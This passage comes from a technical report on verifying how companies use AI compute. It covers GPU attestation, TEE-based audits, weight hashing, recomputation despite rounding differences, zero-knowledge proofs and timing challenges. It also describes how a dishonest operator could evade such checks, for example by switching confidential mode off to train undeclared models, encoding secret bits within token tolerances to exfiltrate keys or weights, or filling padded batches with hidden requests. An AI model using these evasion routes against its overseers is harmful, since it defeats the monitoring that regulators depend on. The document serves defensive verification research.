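After a successful check, NVIDIA's software issues a token that lists the results. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents its fields, and most of them answer the first or the second of the four audit questions:

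| Field | Content | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| `hwmodel` | Model of the GPU | 1: devices present |
| `ueid` | Identifier of the device | 1: devices present |
| `oemid` | Manufacturer of the firmware | 2: software loaded |
| Driver and VBIOS version matches | Whether NVIDIA's reference files fit the versions the GPU reported | 2: software loaded |
| `secboot` | Whether secure boot is on | 2: software loaded |
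| `dbgstat` | Whether debugging functions are on | 2: software loaded |
| `eat_nonce` | The random number from the challenge | None, but it shows that the evidence is fresh |
| `iss` | The service that issued the token | None, but it shows whom the verifier relies on |

Tokens with 1,000 different device identifiers would be good evidence that 1,000 genuine GPUs answered the challenge. They would not show whether the company has other GPUs. They also would not show where the GPUs are, which requires a separate location check.

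The GPU's attestation token covers its firmware and settings but not the program that serves the model. The GPU also can't attest to the driver code running in the virtual machine, because it can't read the machine's private memory. Evidence about that software has to come from the CPU.

The attestation token doesn't identify the GPU kernels that ran, the model's weights or its output, and it doesn't show how long the GPU was busy. Some designs for future chips would add a signed certificate for each workload.

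### From the firmware to a named model

The CPU's report can fill part of this gap. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the CPU measures its software image, which can include the driver and the program that serves the model. If the company publishes the image's source code, the verifier can build the image independently and check that its hash matches the CPU's measurement. The program can hash the weights as it loads them and put the result in a part of the signed report that is free for such data. It also checks the GPU's report and opens the encrypted channel. The verifier then has a chain from the CPU maker's key to a known program, and from there to a particular set of weights and a genuine GPU.

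Some services already combine the two reports. Intel's Trust Authority service checks the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA and returns both results in one token. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a common format for such results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The draft treats a result as valid only for the moment the evidence was collected, so adding a GPU later requires a new attestation.

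Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, show what an audit could do with such a chain. They want users to be able to confirm that an answer came from a model that passed a safety test, even though the developer keeps the weights secret and the auditor keeps the test questions secret. Their protocol has three stages:

1. **Preparation (optional).** A TEE quantizes the developer's model and signs a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
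2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check the TEE's report, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement with the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, together with the score.
3. **Use.** Another TEE loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the published one. With each answer, it signs a statement that ties together the model, the question, the answer and the score.

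This addresses the third audit question without the verifier recomputing the answer to check it. If the TEE is sound, the verifier knows that an inspected program produced the answer from the approved weights.

The prototype ran only on CPUs, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits, on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the unquantized model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU without a TEE.

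| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave reduced the speed by only about 10% but doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the overhead came from running on a CPU instead of a GPU. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, matches the cost of running on a CPU without an enclave. In the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

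Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a finished version on GPUs with confidential computing, which they have not built, could bring the overhead down to about five times. The overhead may be lower still for a service that exchanges little data with the CPU, since the GPU computes at normal speed in confidential mode. Quantization is a separate problem, because a score for one version of a model is not automatically valid for the other. The quantized model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the full one 58.9%, partly because of a different context size.

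### Hashing the weights on the GPU

The chain depends on a hash of the weights, which is slow to compute for large models. A CPU needs several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model, according to Spoczynski and Melara (2025) in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. The two Intel researchers also worry that an attacker with access to the memory could replace the weights after the CPU checks them and before the GPU uses them.

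They propose to hash the weights on the GPU that will run the model. An ordinary hash function has to process a file from beginning to end, which would leave most of a GPU's threads idle, so they use a Merkle tree. The GPU splits the model into chunks and hashes many of them at once, then hashes the results together in groups until a single root hash remains. If fine-tuning changes only one chunk, the GPU has to recompute only that chunk's hash and the hashes above it in the tree.

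The paper describes its hashing programs, speed-up and connection to PyTorch as available on current hardware. Hardware attestation and protection of the check against tampering depend on TDX Connect, Intel's implementation of TDISP, which the paper treats as a future capability. Spoczynski and Melara claim that their method cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. A few seconds is about the best possible, because moving the weights to the GPU takes about three seconds over the 32-gigabyte-per-second link they assume.

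The missing half, attestation, matters most for an audit, because without it the auditor has only the company's word that the hash is correct. The sample code for PyTorch also leaves open the gap that the method is meant to close. It reads the model file once to hash it and again to load it, so an attacker could still replace the file in between.

An H100 in confidential mode might already provide much of what TDX Connect is meant to provide. If an inspected program inside the virtual machine hashed the weights after they reached the GPU's protected memory, the host could no longer replace them unnoticed. The paper doesn't test this combination, and the hash would still reflect only the weights in memory when the GPU computed it.

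### Why error-correcting memory is no substitute

Data-centre GPUs already check their memory constantly, but they do it to correct accidental errors, not to support audits. Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each block of data. A classic design uses 8 for every 64 bits of data. The memory controller computes the check bits from a fixed formula when it writes the block and repeats the calculation when it reads the block. If a cosmic ray has flipped one bit, the controller uses the mismatch to locate and correct it. It can detect two flipped bits but can't repair them.

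The memory error check compares data with what a program last wrote to that address. If the company overwrites the approved weights with others, the controller computes new check bits for the new weights, and every later read succeeds. The check therefore can't detect a false claim about the weights. To do that, the verifier needs an earlier commitment to the approved weights.

Error correction can still help in a dispute. If the memory corrects most random faults, a company can less plausibly blame a wrong answer on one. But memory repairs can also make a GPU fail attestation when nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel in a Hopper GPU, which changes the GPU's measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so attestation fails.

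### Switched-off modes and other machines

Even perfect reports cover only the GPUs and hours for which the company produces them. The host can turn confidential mode on or off by issuing a command and then resetting the GPU. The company could serve the approved model in confidential mode during the day, sending the verifier genuine reports, then switch the mode off at night to train another model and switch it back on in the morning.

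The verifier could make this harder by demanding continuous evidence. NVIDIA's confidential mode gives each GPU to one virtual machine at a time, and a reset destroys the keys they share. A virtual machine could therefore show that it had held the GPU throughout by signing a message every few minutes and confirming each time that its channel to the GPU was still open. If the virtual machine's software could only serve the approved model, the GPU could not have been used for a training run during that time. This would largely answer the fourth question for the GPUs that take part.

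It would require an image that gives the company no way to start other programs, and someone would have to inspect it thoroughly. Crashes and repairs would also interrupt the messages, so a gap would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating. An eight-hour gap across the whole cluster would leave 8,000 GPU-hours unexplained. An undeclared second cluster would still go undetected.

### Trust in the vendor and physical attacks

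All of this evidence depends on the companies that make the chips. NVIDIA creates the device keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. It could in principle certify a key that belongs to no real GPU, or sign firmware that reports false measurements. A verifier can run the checking software itself, even offline, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values, and NVIDIA cautions that an offline verifier's information on revoked certificates may be out of date.

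Outsiders can't easily check whether this trust is justified, because the firmware is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that NVIDIA's patents and a talk by its engineers attribute the attestation to two different processors on the chip. The paper also analyzed six data paths between CPU and GPU, but couldn't resolve the one for CUDA programs because that software is closed too. That path is probably the most important for an audit, since it carries the company's actual work.

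Published attacks have undermined the attestation of confidential virtual machines on both AMD and Intel CPUs. Vendors usually respond by updating the firmware or the CPU's microcode, and a verifier can then reject reports from older versions. NVIDIA does not claim to stop attacks that need elaborate physical access. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the connection between CPU and GPU, but explicitly exclude sophisticated ones from the threat model.

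That is a sensible boundary for a cloud customer. A provider's employee is unlikely to open a chip package to read one customer's data, and the attempt could easily destroy the chip. NVIDIA leaves data in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory unencrypted because it considers memory inside the package safe from everyday tools. But an owner who wants to defeat an audit has plenty of time and can accept losing some chips. If a laboratory ruined 20 GPUs while learning to extract a key, the company would lose 2% of its cluster.

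Individual device keys limit the damage from stolen keys, because the company would need 100 stolen keys to hide 100 GPUs, as long as the verifier requires a different identifier for each GPU.

To depend less on any one vendor, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit separately on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party could decide which result to believe. A government that distrusts one manufacturer might accept another. This would put the company at greater risk, because every TEE would hold a copy of the company's weights, and an attacker would need to break only one of them.

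## Checking results by recomputation or proof

Relying on evidence from a GPU's own keys and firmware means trusting the vendor. A verifier can also address the third audit question (did the GPUs carry out the stated computation correctly?) without trusting the chip, by checking the company's results directly. The verifier can repeat some of the work on a second machine and compare the results, or the company can prove mathematically that a result follows from the approved weights.

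### Sampling records and repeating them

A recomputation audit starts from the hashes the company has handed over for its requests and answers. Each record must also include any settings that affect the answer, such as the random seed, and the company hashes the record together with the hash of the approved weights. The verifier picks some records at random, and the company opens them in a protected environment. A second machine then runs the approved model on the recorded inputs and compares its answers with the recorded ones.

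The company must hand over its hashes before it learns which records the verifier will pick, because otherwise it could falsify the records that won't be checked. The verifier still needs an independent source, such as network taps, to confirm that the records match the real traffic.

Suppose that *n* records are false and the verifier picks each record with probability *p*. The company escapes only if the verifier misses every false record, so

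chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the verifier checks one record in a thousand, it has a 10% chance of catching a company that falsified 100 records, a 63% chance at 1,000, and a 99% chance at about 4,600. If the company answered ten million requests during the month, 4,600 is less than 0.05% of them.

This check takes little compute, since repeating 0.1% of the work of 1,000 GPUs requires about one GPU, but it is likely to miss rare events. If the company needs only one false record, perhaps to smuggle out a single message, the verifier has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it.

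### Why two honest GPUs can disagree

Recomputation relies on a second machine getting the same answer when it runs the computation correctly. GPUs often get different answers because they round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers.

BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 257 has to become 256 or 258, and the standard rule picks 256. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 then has two possible values:

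(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

GPUs usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format, where the same thing happens with 16,777,216 in place of 256.

Every number in a matrix product is a sum, often of thousands of terms. To keep all its circuits busy, a GPU splits these sums into pieces, computes the pieces in parallel and then adds the partial results. Where it splits a sum determines the order of the additions.

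Batch size affects the cuts. A server processes several users' requests together, as a batch, so that it reads the weights from memory only once for all of them. *Detent* (2026) traces how batch size affects the arithmetic. FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for the attention step, in which a model relates the words of a text to each other, uses the batch to set the number and width of the pieces. When several GPUs share a model, the routine that adds up their partial results picks its method based on how much data the batch sends.

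Results also depend on the choice of kernel, which can change with a software update. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran the same model under CUDA 11.8 and 12.1 and found that intermediate values differed by 1–5%. Every bit stayed the same between versions 12.8 and 12.9 on an A100.

The GPU model can affect the result because tensor cores, NVIDIA's circuits for multiplying matrices, have part of the order of addition built in. An A100 tensor core adds eight products to the running total at once, while other designs use different groupings. Cankaya got identical bits from A100s on two kinds of board, and from H100s and H200s, but an A40 gave different bits from an A100 of the same generation.

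Cankaya got the same bits in repeated runs when the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. The one exception was atomic addition, an instruction that lets many threads add to the same number in whatever order they arrive. That order changes from run to run. In these tests, only some kernels for integer-quantized weights used atomic addition.

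A tiny rounding difference can change a language model's answer. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and when two candidates are almost tied, rounding can decide which one it picks. All later text then builds on that token. A second machine therefore has to follow the recorded text and check each token given the ones before it.

### Accepting a tolerance

The verifier can accept that honest machines differ slightly and look only for differences that are too large. *DiFR* (2025) does this for each token. A model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit. To vary its answers, the server adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed, it can generate the same noise and calculate the totals itself. It then measures

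gap = highest total − total of the token that the company reported

The gap is zero if both machines prefer the same token. Rounding on an honest machine sometimes produces a small gap when two totals are nearly equal, but a more heavily quantized model produces larger gaps more often. In a test on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the method reliably detected every misconfiguration within a few thousand tokens. It works with unmodified vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models.

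A dishonest company can still hide data within the tolerance. Whenever two tokens would both pass, it can choose between them to encode one secret bit. If that happens once in every 100 tokens, a service that produces a billion tokens a day could leak 1.25 megabytes a day in ordinary-looking answers. At that rate, leaking 100 gigabytes of weights would take more than 200 years, but leaking an encryption key or a short message would take moments. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reduces this leak by estimating how likely each reported token would be under honest rounding noise. According to Cankaya, such statistical methods can limit the leak but can't eliminate it.

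A tolerance can also hide extra work. Cankaya tested which changes a verifier could notice if the company used one GPU model, such as an A100, and the verifier repeated the work on another, such as an H100. The table gives the size of each change relative to the difference caused by the hardware alone. A value near 1 means that the verifier cannot distinguish the change from the hardware difference.

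| Undeclared change | Reading the prompt | Generating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another 4-bit quantization format | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Another program for attention | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Another batch size, from 1 to 17 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Another kernel for the same quantized weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Each layer split over 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | 0.90 | Not tested |

The verifier would detect a different quantization format but not a different batch size. A company that declares eight requests per batch and runs twelve could therefore use a third of each batch for undeclared requests.

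### Forcing a fixed order

If every machine adds in the same order, honest results match exactly and the verifier needs no tolerance. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepOps, a library that does this across different GPU models. The entries of a matrix product don't depend on each other, so the GPU can compute them in any order. RepOps fixes only the order of additions within each entry, doing them one after another. A product of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices has 67 million entries, more than enough to keep a GPU busy. Small matrices leave circuits idle, and for 256 × 256 matrices RepOps took about three times as long as NVIDIA's ordinary routines.

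RepOps makes it possible to settle disputes cheaply. In Verde, a client gives the same job to two providers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power can find out who is wrong:

1. Both providers send hashes of their saved training states. The referee finds the first interval that starts with matching hashes and ends with different ones.
2. The providers repeat only that interval and save states more often. With 20 saved states per round, three rounds narrow 8,000 training steps down to one.
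3. Both send hashes of every operation within that step, and the referee finds the first operation where they differ.
4. If they disagree about the operation's inputs or its place in the model, the referee can decide from the hashes and the model's description. If they disagree about its output, the referee computes that one operation itself.

The providers repeat less than 6% of the training, and the referee's operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee accepts the right result if at least one provider is honest. In an audit, the verifier's machine could act as the second provider. The procedure would show which operation went wrong, but not whether the cause was a fault or fraud.

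A company that serves a model on one type of GPU only needs to remove the effect of the batch to make results reproducible. Batch-invariant kernels, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab introduced in 2025, use the same order of operations for every batch size. Cankaya estimates that they reduce throughput by about 20%. *LLM-42* (2026) found a larger slowdown when only some requests need reproducible answers, because one such request forces its whole batch onto the slower kernels. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, claims that the batch-invariant kernels behind its V4 models add minimal overhead.

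Another option is to keep the fast kernels and always give them a batch of the same shape, so that they always split the work the same way. *CoRun* (2026) does this by filling incomplete batches with padding. This relies on most kernels giving a request the same result regardless of its position in a fixed-shape batch or the contents of the other requests. *BlockLock* (2026) tested a similar method against vLLM's batch-invariant kernels. For training, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, preprint, June 2026) reports the overhead of switching standard software to reproducible settings.

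| Method | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | Llama with 1 billion parameters, one A100 | 58% more time to run, 67% to train |
| RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | Llama with 8 billion parameters, one A100 | 98% more time to run, 126% to fine-tune |
| Batch-invariant kernels (*LLM-42*) | 11 requests, one of which needs a reproducible answer | 56% lower throughput |
| Batch-invariant kernels (*BlockLock*) | Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, batches of four | More than twice the latency |
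| Fixed batch shape (*BlockLock*) | The same | 5.4–6.9% more latency |
| Reproducible training (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Llama with 7 billion parameters, eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% more time |

The RepOps figures probably understate the overhead for a real service. The library supports only 32-bit numbers and jobs on a single GPU, and the ordinary software it was compared with also used 32-bit numbers. Commercial services mostly use 16 bits or fewer, which tensor cores process much faster. Splitting layers over several GPUs is also a problem for reproducible training. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the reproducible settings for adding up the GPUs' partial results reduce the bandwidth between them by 64–89%.

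A fixed order has a drawback for audits, because if the batch size no longer affects the answers, auditors can't use the answers as evidence of it. A company that pads its batches could also replace the padding with undeclared requests without changing a single bit of the declared answers.

### Recording the original order

Cankaya, the first author of the network-tap design, proposes to leave the company's software as it is and record what the verifier needs to reproduce its rounding. The list has five items:

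1. The GPU model.
2. The exact weights, in the quantized form that the company uses.
3. How the company divides the model between GPUs.
4. The versions of all software, including any custom kernels.
5. The batch size each time the model runs.

The first four rarely change. The fifth adds one number for each token generated, or slightly more if the server mixes new prompts with answers in progress. In the tests, the contents of other requests in a batch never affected the result, so the verifier only needs to know how many there were. The company can save a hash of one intermediate result from the last layer, which depends on nearly everything before it, instead of storing the model's huge intermediate results, and the check then gives a pass or fail.

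The verifier doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary CPUs and imitates every rounding step of four NVIDIA GPUs (A100, L40, L40S and H100). This required models of the tensor cores' internal sums, and tables of the GPUs' slightly inexact results for functions such as exponentials, one of which took up 4 gigabytes. The program reproduced the GPUs' results for the main parts of Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. In the attention part, it matched all 71 million values in a test with 4,000 tokens. It failed only on the H100 with very short texts, where NVIDIA's library sometimes uses an undocumented kernel. At 100 tokens, 38% of the values in one operation differed. The H100 gave the same results with its confidential mode on or off.

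Emulating a GPU on CPUs is slow, but checking only a random sample keeps the total work small. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that rerunning 50 batches a day, each with 64 requests, would need about three server CPUs for the raw arithmetic alone. A more demanding case, with ten times as many batches and much longer texts, would need about 275. Emulation multiplies both figures by at least ten, bringing them to roughly 30 and 2,750 CPUs.

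The smaller case counts as 3,200 checks, which again gives 96% confidence at a false-record rate of 0.1% if the false records are scattered. If the company falsifies whole batches instead, the verifier has made only 50 independent checks, and its chance of catching the company drops to about 5%. The verifier should therefore pick individual requests from many batches, even if each check then takes more work.

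Exact recomputation also can't always detect a falsely declared batch size. Neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results, and with prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stopped affecting prompt processing.

Cankaya covers only running models on NVIDIA GPUs. Training is harder to recompute because some of its kernels use atomic additions, and recording the settings isn't enough to reproduce their order. Leading developers already prefer reproducible alternatives to these kernels because they make training more stable. Arun and colleagues also describe a method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh in which the company computes in 64-bit numbers, rounds to 32 bits and saves some of its rounding decisions for the verifier to copy. For a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, this method produced 18 megabytes of data per training step and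 made training 20–40% slower.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a verifier can check a matrix product with much less work than it took to compute. Freivalds invented the method in 1977. Suppose the company claims that *AB* = *C*, where all three are *n* × *n* matrices. The verifier picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and calculates *Br*, then *A*(*Br*), and then *Cr*. If *C* is correct, *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*.

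*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains why a wrong product fails at least half the time. Let *D* be the error, *AB* − *C*, and suppose that its entry in row *j* and column *k* is not zero. Row *j* of *Dr* is then

*D*<sub>*jk*</sub> × *r*<sub>*k*</sub> + (terms that don't depend on *r*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Changing *r*<sub>*k*</sub> from 0 to 1 changes this sum, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. Because the verifier chose *r*<sub>*k*</sub> at random, it misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Five rounds with fresh random columns lower that bound to 1/32.

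Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 3*n*² multiplications. The full product takes *n*³. With *n* = 8,192 and five rounds, the check needs

15*n*² ÷ *n*³ = 15 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 1/550

of the arithmetic. It can also be much more reliable for the same work. *Maverick* (2026) uses a version in a finite field, a set of numbers such as the integers modulo a prime, in which arithmetic wraps around and never needs rounding. If the verifier draws each entry of *r* from the whole field instead of from zeros and ones, one round misses an error with a probability of at most one divided by the size of the field. For a field with two billion elements, that is one in two billion.

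The 1/32 bound assumes exact arithmetic. In floating point, the two sides round differently even if *C* is correct, so Monfared and colleagues accept any difference below a small tolerance. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), which uses the check to let a TEE verify attention results from an untrusted GPU, sets this tolerance by observing honest runs. An error below the tolerance can still pass the check.

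The check also saves less time in practice than in theory. Ten rounds on matrices with 16,384 rows should take less than 0.2% of the work of computing the product, by the formula. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that a simple implementation took 3–12% as long as the product at that size and above, and 2 to 29 times as long at small sizes. Combining the random columns into one narrow matrix reduces this overhead considerably.

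Freivalds' check helps least when a model generates text. For a single request, the model multiplies its weights by one column at a time, and checking that takes as much work as repeating it. In a batch of 64 requests, the product has 64 columns, so one round of the check can reduce the work by at most a factor of 64. The verifier also needs the matrices themselves. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a verifier with only a hash of secret weights can't multiply them by a random column. The company would have to reveal its weights or use a method that keeps them hidden.

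### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from the committed weights without revealing anything else about them. The company writes the model's computation as a large set of equations over a finite field, then convinces the verifier that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all of them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes three building blocks that most such proofs use.

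The first is a commitment to the weights and the intermediate values. Proofs need a special kind of commitment, which lets the company reveal the result of a particular calculation on the hidden data and show that the result matches the commitment.

The second, sumcheck, proves that a long sum has the claimed value. For example, the company claims that four hidden numbers, 2, 5, 1 and 4, add up to 12. The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 2 − *x* + 3*y* gives these numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

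1. The company adds up the two values of *y* but leaves *x* open, and sends the result, 7 − 2*x*.
2. The verifier sets *x* to 0 and to 1 and gets 7 and 5, which add up to 12. It then picks a random value, say *x* = 3, for which the formula gives 1. The company now has to show that *f*(3, 0) + *f*(3, 1) = 1.
3. The company sends the formula for *x* = 3, which is −1 + 3*y*. The verifier gets −1 and 2, which add up to 1. It picks another random value, say *y* = 2, and gets 5.
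4. The company uses its commitment to show that *f*(3, 2) really is 5.

If the company had claimed 13, it would have had to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random *x* almost certainly gives a value that doesn't fit the hidden numbers. The company would then have to keep defending false claims until a check against the commitment exposed them. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 8,192 products takes 13 rounds. The verifier does very little work, but the company has to process all the terms.

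Lookups handle functions that are awkward to express as sums and products, such as exponentials. Both sides agree in advance on a table of valid input-output pairs, and the company proves that every pair it used is in the table.

### Why proofs are slow on GPUs

Tensor cores are fast because they multiply short numbers, usually of 8 or 16 bits, and in floating point they discard digits that don't fit. The finite-field arithmetic used in proofs must be exact, and the field's elements are between 31 and about 256 bits long. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers in 32-bit pieces takes 64 smaller multiplications, plus more work to find the remainder. Most GPU software for proofs therefore uses the slower circuits for ordinary integers instead of tensor cores. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites an exception from 2026, TensorZKP, which builds field arithmetic from many short multiplications on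 tensor cores. Its developers report that it is 36 times faster than an ordinary GPU version, but they didn't test it on an AI model.

The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. This fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

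Rounding also causes problems, so existing systems convert the model to whole or fixed-point numbers before proving anything. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such a proof covers a different computation from the one the GPU carried out. They consider this acceptable for running a model but not for training, where the aim is to show that particular operations took place. For the company in the running example, the simplest solution would be to serve its users the same converted model.

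### What proofs cost

Published figures for the overhead of these checks vary widely, as does the evidence behind them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* collects figures from developers and adds its own measurements.

| System and job | Developers' figure | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM: one pass over 2,048 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one A100 | About 25.5 minutes for 7 billion parameters, extrapolated from one layer |
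| VeriLoRA: one fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds, about 1,000 times the unproved step | 5,000 to 11,100 times for 7 billion parameters |
| DeepProve: text from Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens per minute at best | 57 per minute in a setting where the developers report 64 |
| Attestable: text from Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second on one H100 | None |

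Peer-reviewed conferences accepted the first three systems. The survey's slower result for zkLLM came from a different version of the software and a different type of A100 board, so it is not a strict replication. More important for an audit than the speed, the version the survey tested didn't tie the weights' values to the claim it proved, so a run with altered weights still passed. A verifier would have to inspect the proof software as carefully as any other part of the audit.

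Attestable's figure is a vendor claim, announced in August 2026 together with $20 million of investment. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a technology company's blog post from the same month, compares the announcement with the technical details. Attestable calls its results "alpha", limits texts to 16,000 tokens and converts all matrix products to 8-bit integers. It doesn't name its proof system, so outsiders can't assess the system's security, and it has released nothing that would let them repeat the test. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed, since the integers may explain part of the speed. Tensor cores can multiply 8-bit integers exactly, and if the totals stay small enough, the results are also valid in a finite field.

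In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026), the AI developer Anthropic describes its own system, FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help check whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

Sampling can reduce the computing needed for proofs, just as it does for recomputation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters and found that proving it took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. If proving an answer took 300 times as much computing as producing it, proving one answer in a thousand would increase the company's computing by 30%, while recomputing one in a thousand would add 0.1%. The advantage of proofs is secrecy, because the company never has to put its weights on a second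 machine that the verifier also trusts.

For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system based on sampling. The company would hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, while network taps would hash the traffic between servers. When the verifier challenged a step, the company would repeat it on its GPUs and prove that randomly chosen results match the hashes. The proof would imitate the GPU's floating-point rounding instead of converting the model. They estimate that this would make training about 2–10% more expensive, while an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues was roughly 500,000 times the cost. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the lower one excludes the cost of generating the proofs, and sampling leaves most steps without one. Nobody has built the system. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved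 problems.

### Correct answers and undeclared work

Recomputation and proofs both start from declared records, so neither can reveal an undeclared training run at night. Similarly, *Seal, Then Sample* acknowledges that its proofs of language model output don't show how much computing the company's hardware did, even if the company proves every part of every answer.

Exact recomputation can reveal some hidden work that shares a batch with declared requests, because the extra requests often change the rounding in the declared results. A separate program that runs between batches doesn't change those results, so recomputation can't reveal it.

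Both methods help a verifier subtract declared work from a cluster's total capacity, because they confirm that the declared answers are correct. But a correct answer may have taken less work than the company claims. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites an attack in which a provider chooses weights that make a large model equivalent to a much smaller one. The proof is still valid, although a short calculation would give the same answers. A company could declare such a model, claim the GPU time of a large one and use the leftover time for something else. A regulator that examines the weights before approving them might notice.

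The company could also write faster kernels for an approved model and not disclose the time it saves. Exact recomputation will expose the new kernels if they add numbers in a different order, but not if they keep the old order, because the results will then be identical.

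## Timing challenges that need no trusted chip

Timing challenges can give evidence of how a GPU spent its time, including time that declared records don't cover. The verifier gives the GPU a task whose fastest time on that GPU model is known and measures how long the answer takes. A correct answer that arrives on time is evidence that the GPU spent that time on the task. The chip doesn't need a built-in secret key.

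Suppose the best program for the task takes 10 seconds and occupies the entire GPU. If the answer arrives after 10.2 seconds, the GPU had at most 0.2 seconds for other work, or about 2% of the time. If it arrives after 13 seconds, a hidden job could have used almost a quarter of the time, although a slow network could also explain the delay.

The inference depends on four conditions:

- The task includes a fresh random number, so the company can't prepare the answer.
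- The verifier can check the answer.
- The company has no faster program than the one behind the time limit.
- No other machine can answer in time.

Random numbers and checkable answers are easy to arrange, but it is much harder to rule out that the company has better code or another machine.

### SAGE, step by step

SAGE, the timing-based check by Ivanov and colleagues, applies this idea to NVIDIA's A100. Its verifier is a small program on the server's own CPU, inside an Intel SGX enclave, a TEE that protects a single program. An outsider checks the enclave's attestation, and the enclave then checks the GPU:

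1. The enclave copies a checksum program into the GPU's memory.
2. It sends a random challenge for each multiprocessor (SM) and starts a timer.
3. Every thread uses the challenge to fill its registers with pseudo-random values. It then repeats a loop that reads a random piece of the checksum program's own code and mixes it into a running checksum.
4. The GPU adds up the threads' checksums and returns the total.
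5. The enclave computes the same total on the CPU. It continues only if the GPU's answer was correct and on time.
6. The enclave and the GPU agree on a secret key.
7. The program on the GPU hashes the user's kernel to confirm that it is the right one, and then launches it. From then on, it accepts only commands authenticated with the secret key.

Any change to the checksum program alters the checksum. An attacker could try to hide a change by keeping a clean copy elsewhere in memory and redirecting reads to it. But the attacker can't predict which reads will hit the changed code, so they need extra instructions in every round of the loop.

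The program leaves as little of the GPU idle as possible so that those instructions slow it down. On an A100, it runs 2,048 threads on each of the 108 SMs and uses all their registers. A program that needs more registers has to use slower memory, where an access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4. Reading from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 cycles, and the threads do arithmetic while they wait.

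SAGE can also use the current checksum to rewrite one of its own instructions in every round. This makes the result depend on the code that is running, not only on the code that the program reads.

SAGE's key exchange has to work without a built-in key. Diffie–Hellman alone can't stop an impostor from taking the GPU's place, so the GPU authenticates its first message with the checksum. An impostor would have to compute the checksum just as fast to send that message in time. Ivanov and colleagues verified the exchange with Tamarin, a tool for analyzing security protocols, assuming the checksum stays secret for that short time. The GPU also needs random numbers that an attacker who knows all the code can't predict. It generates them by having many threads write to the same memory location at once, which takes about 8 milliseconds for 256 bits.

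### Results on the A100

Ivanov and colleagues measured four versions of the checksum program. The last column gives the time an AMD and an Intel server processor took to compute the expected answer.

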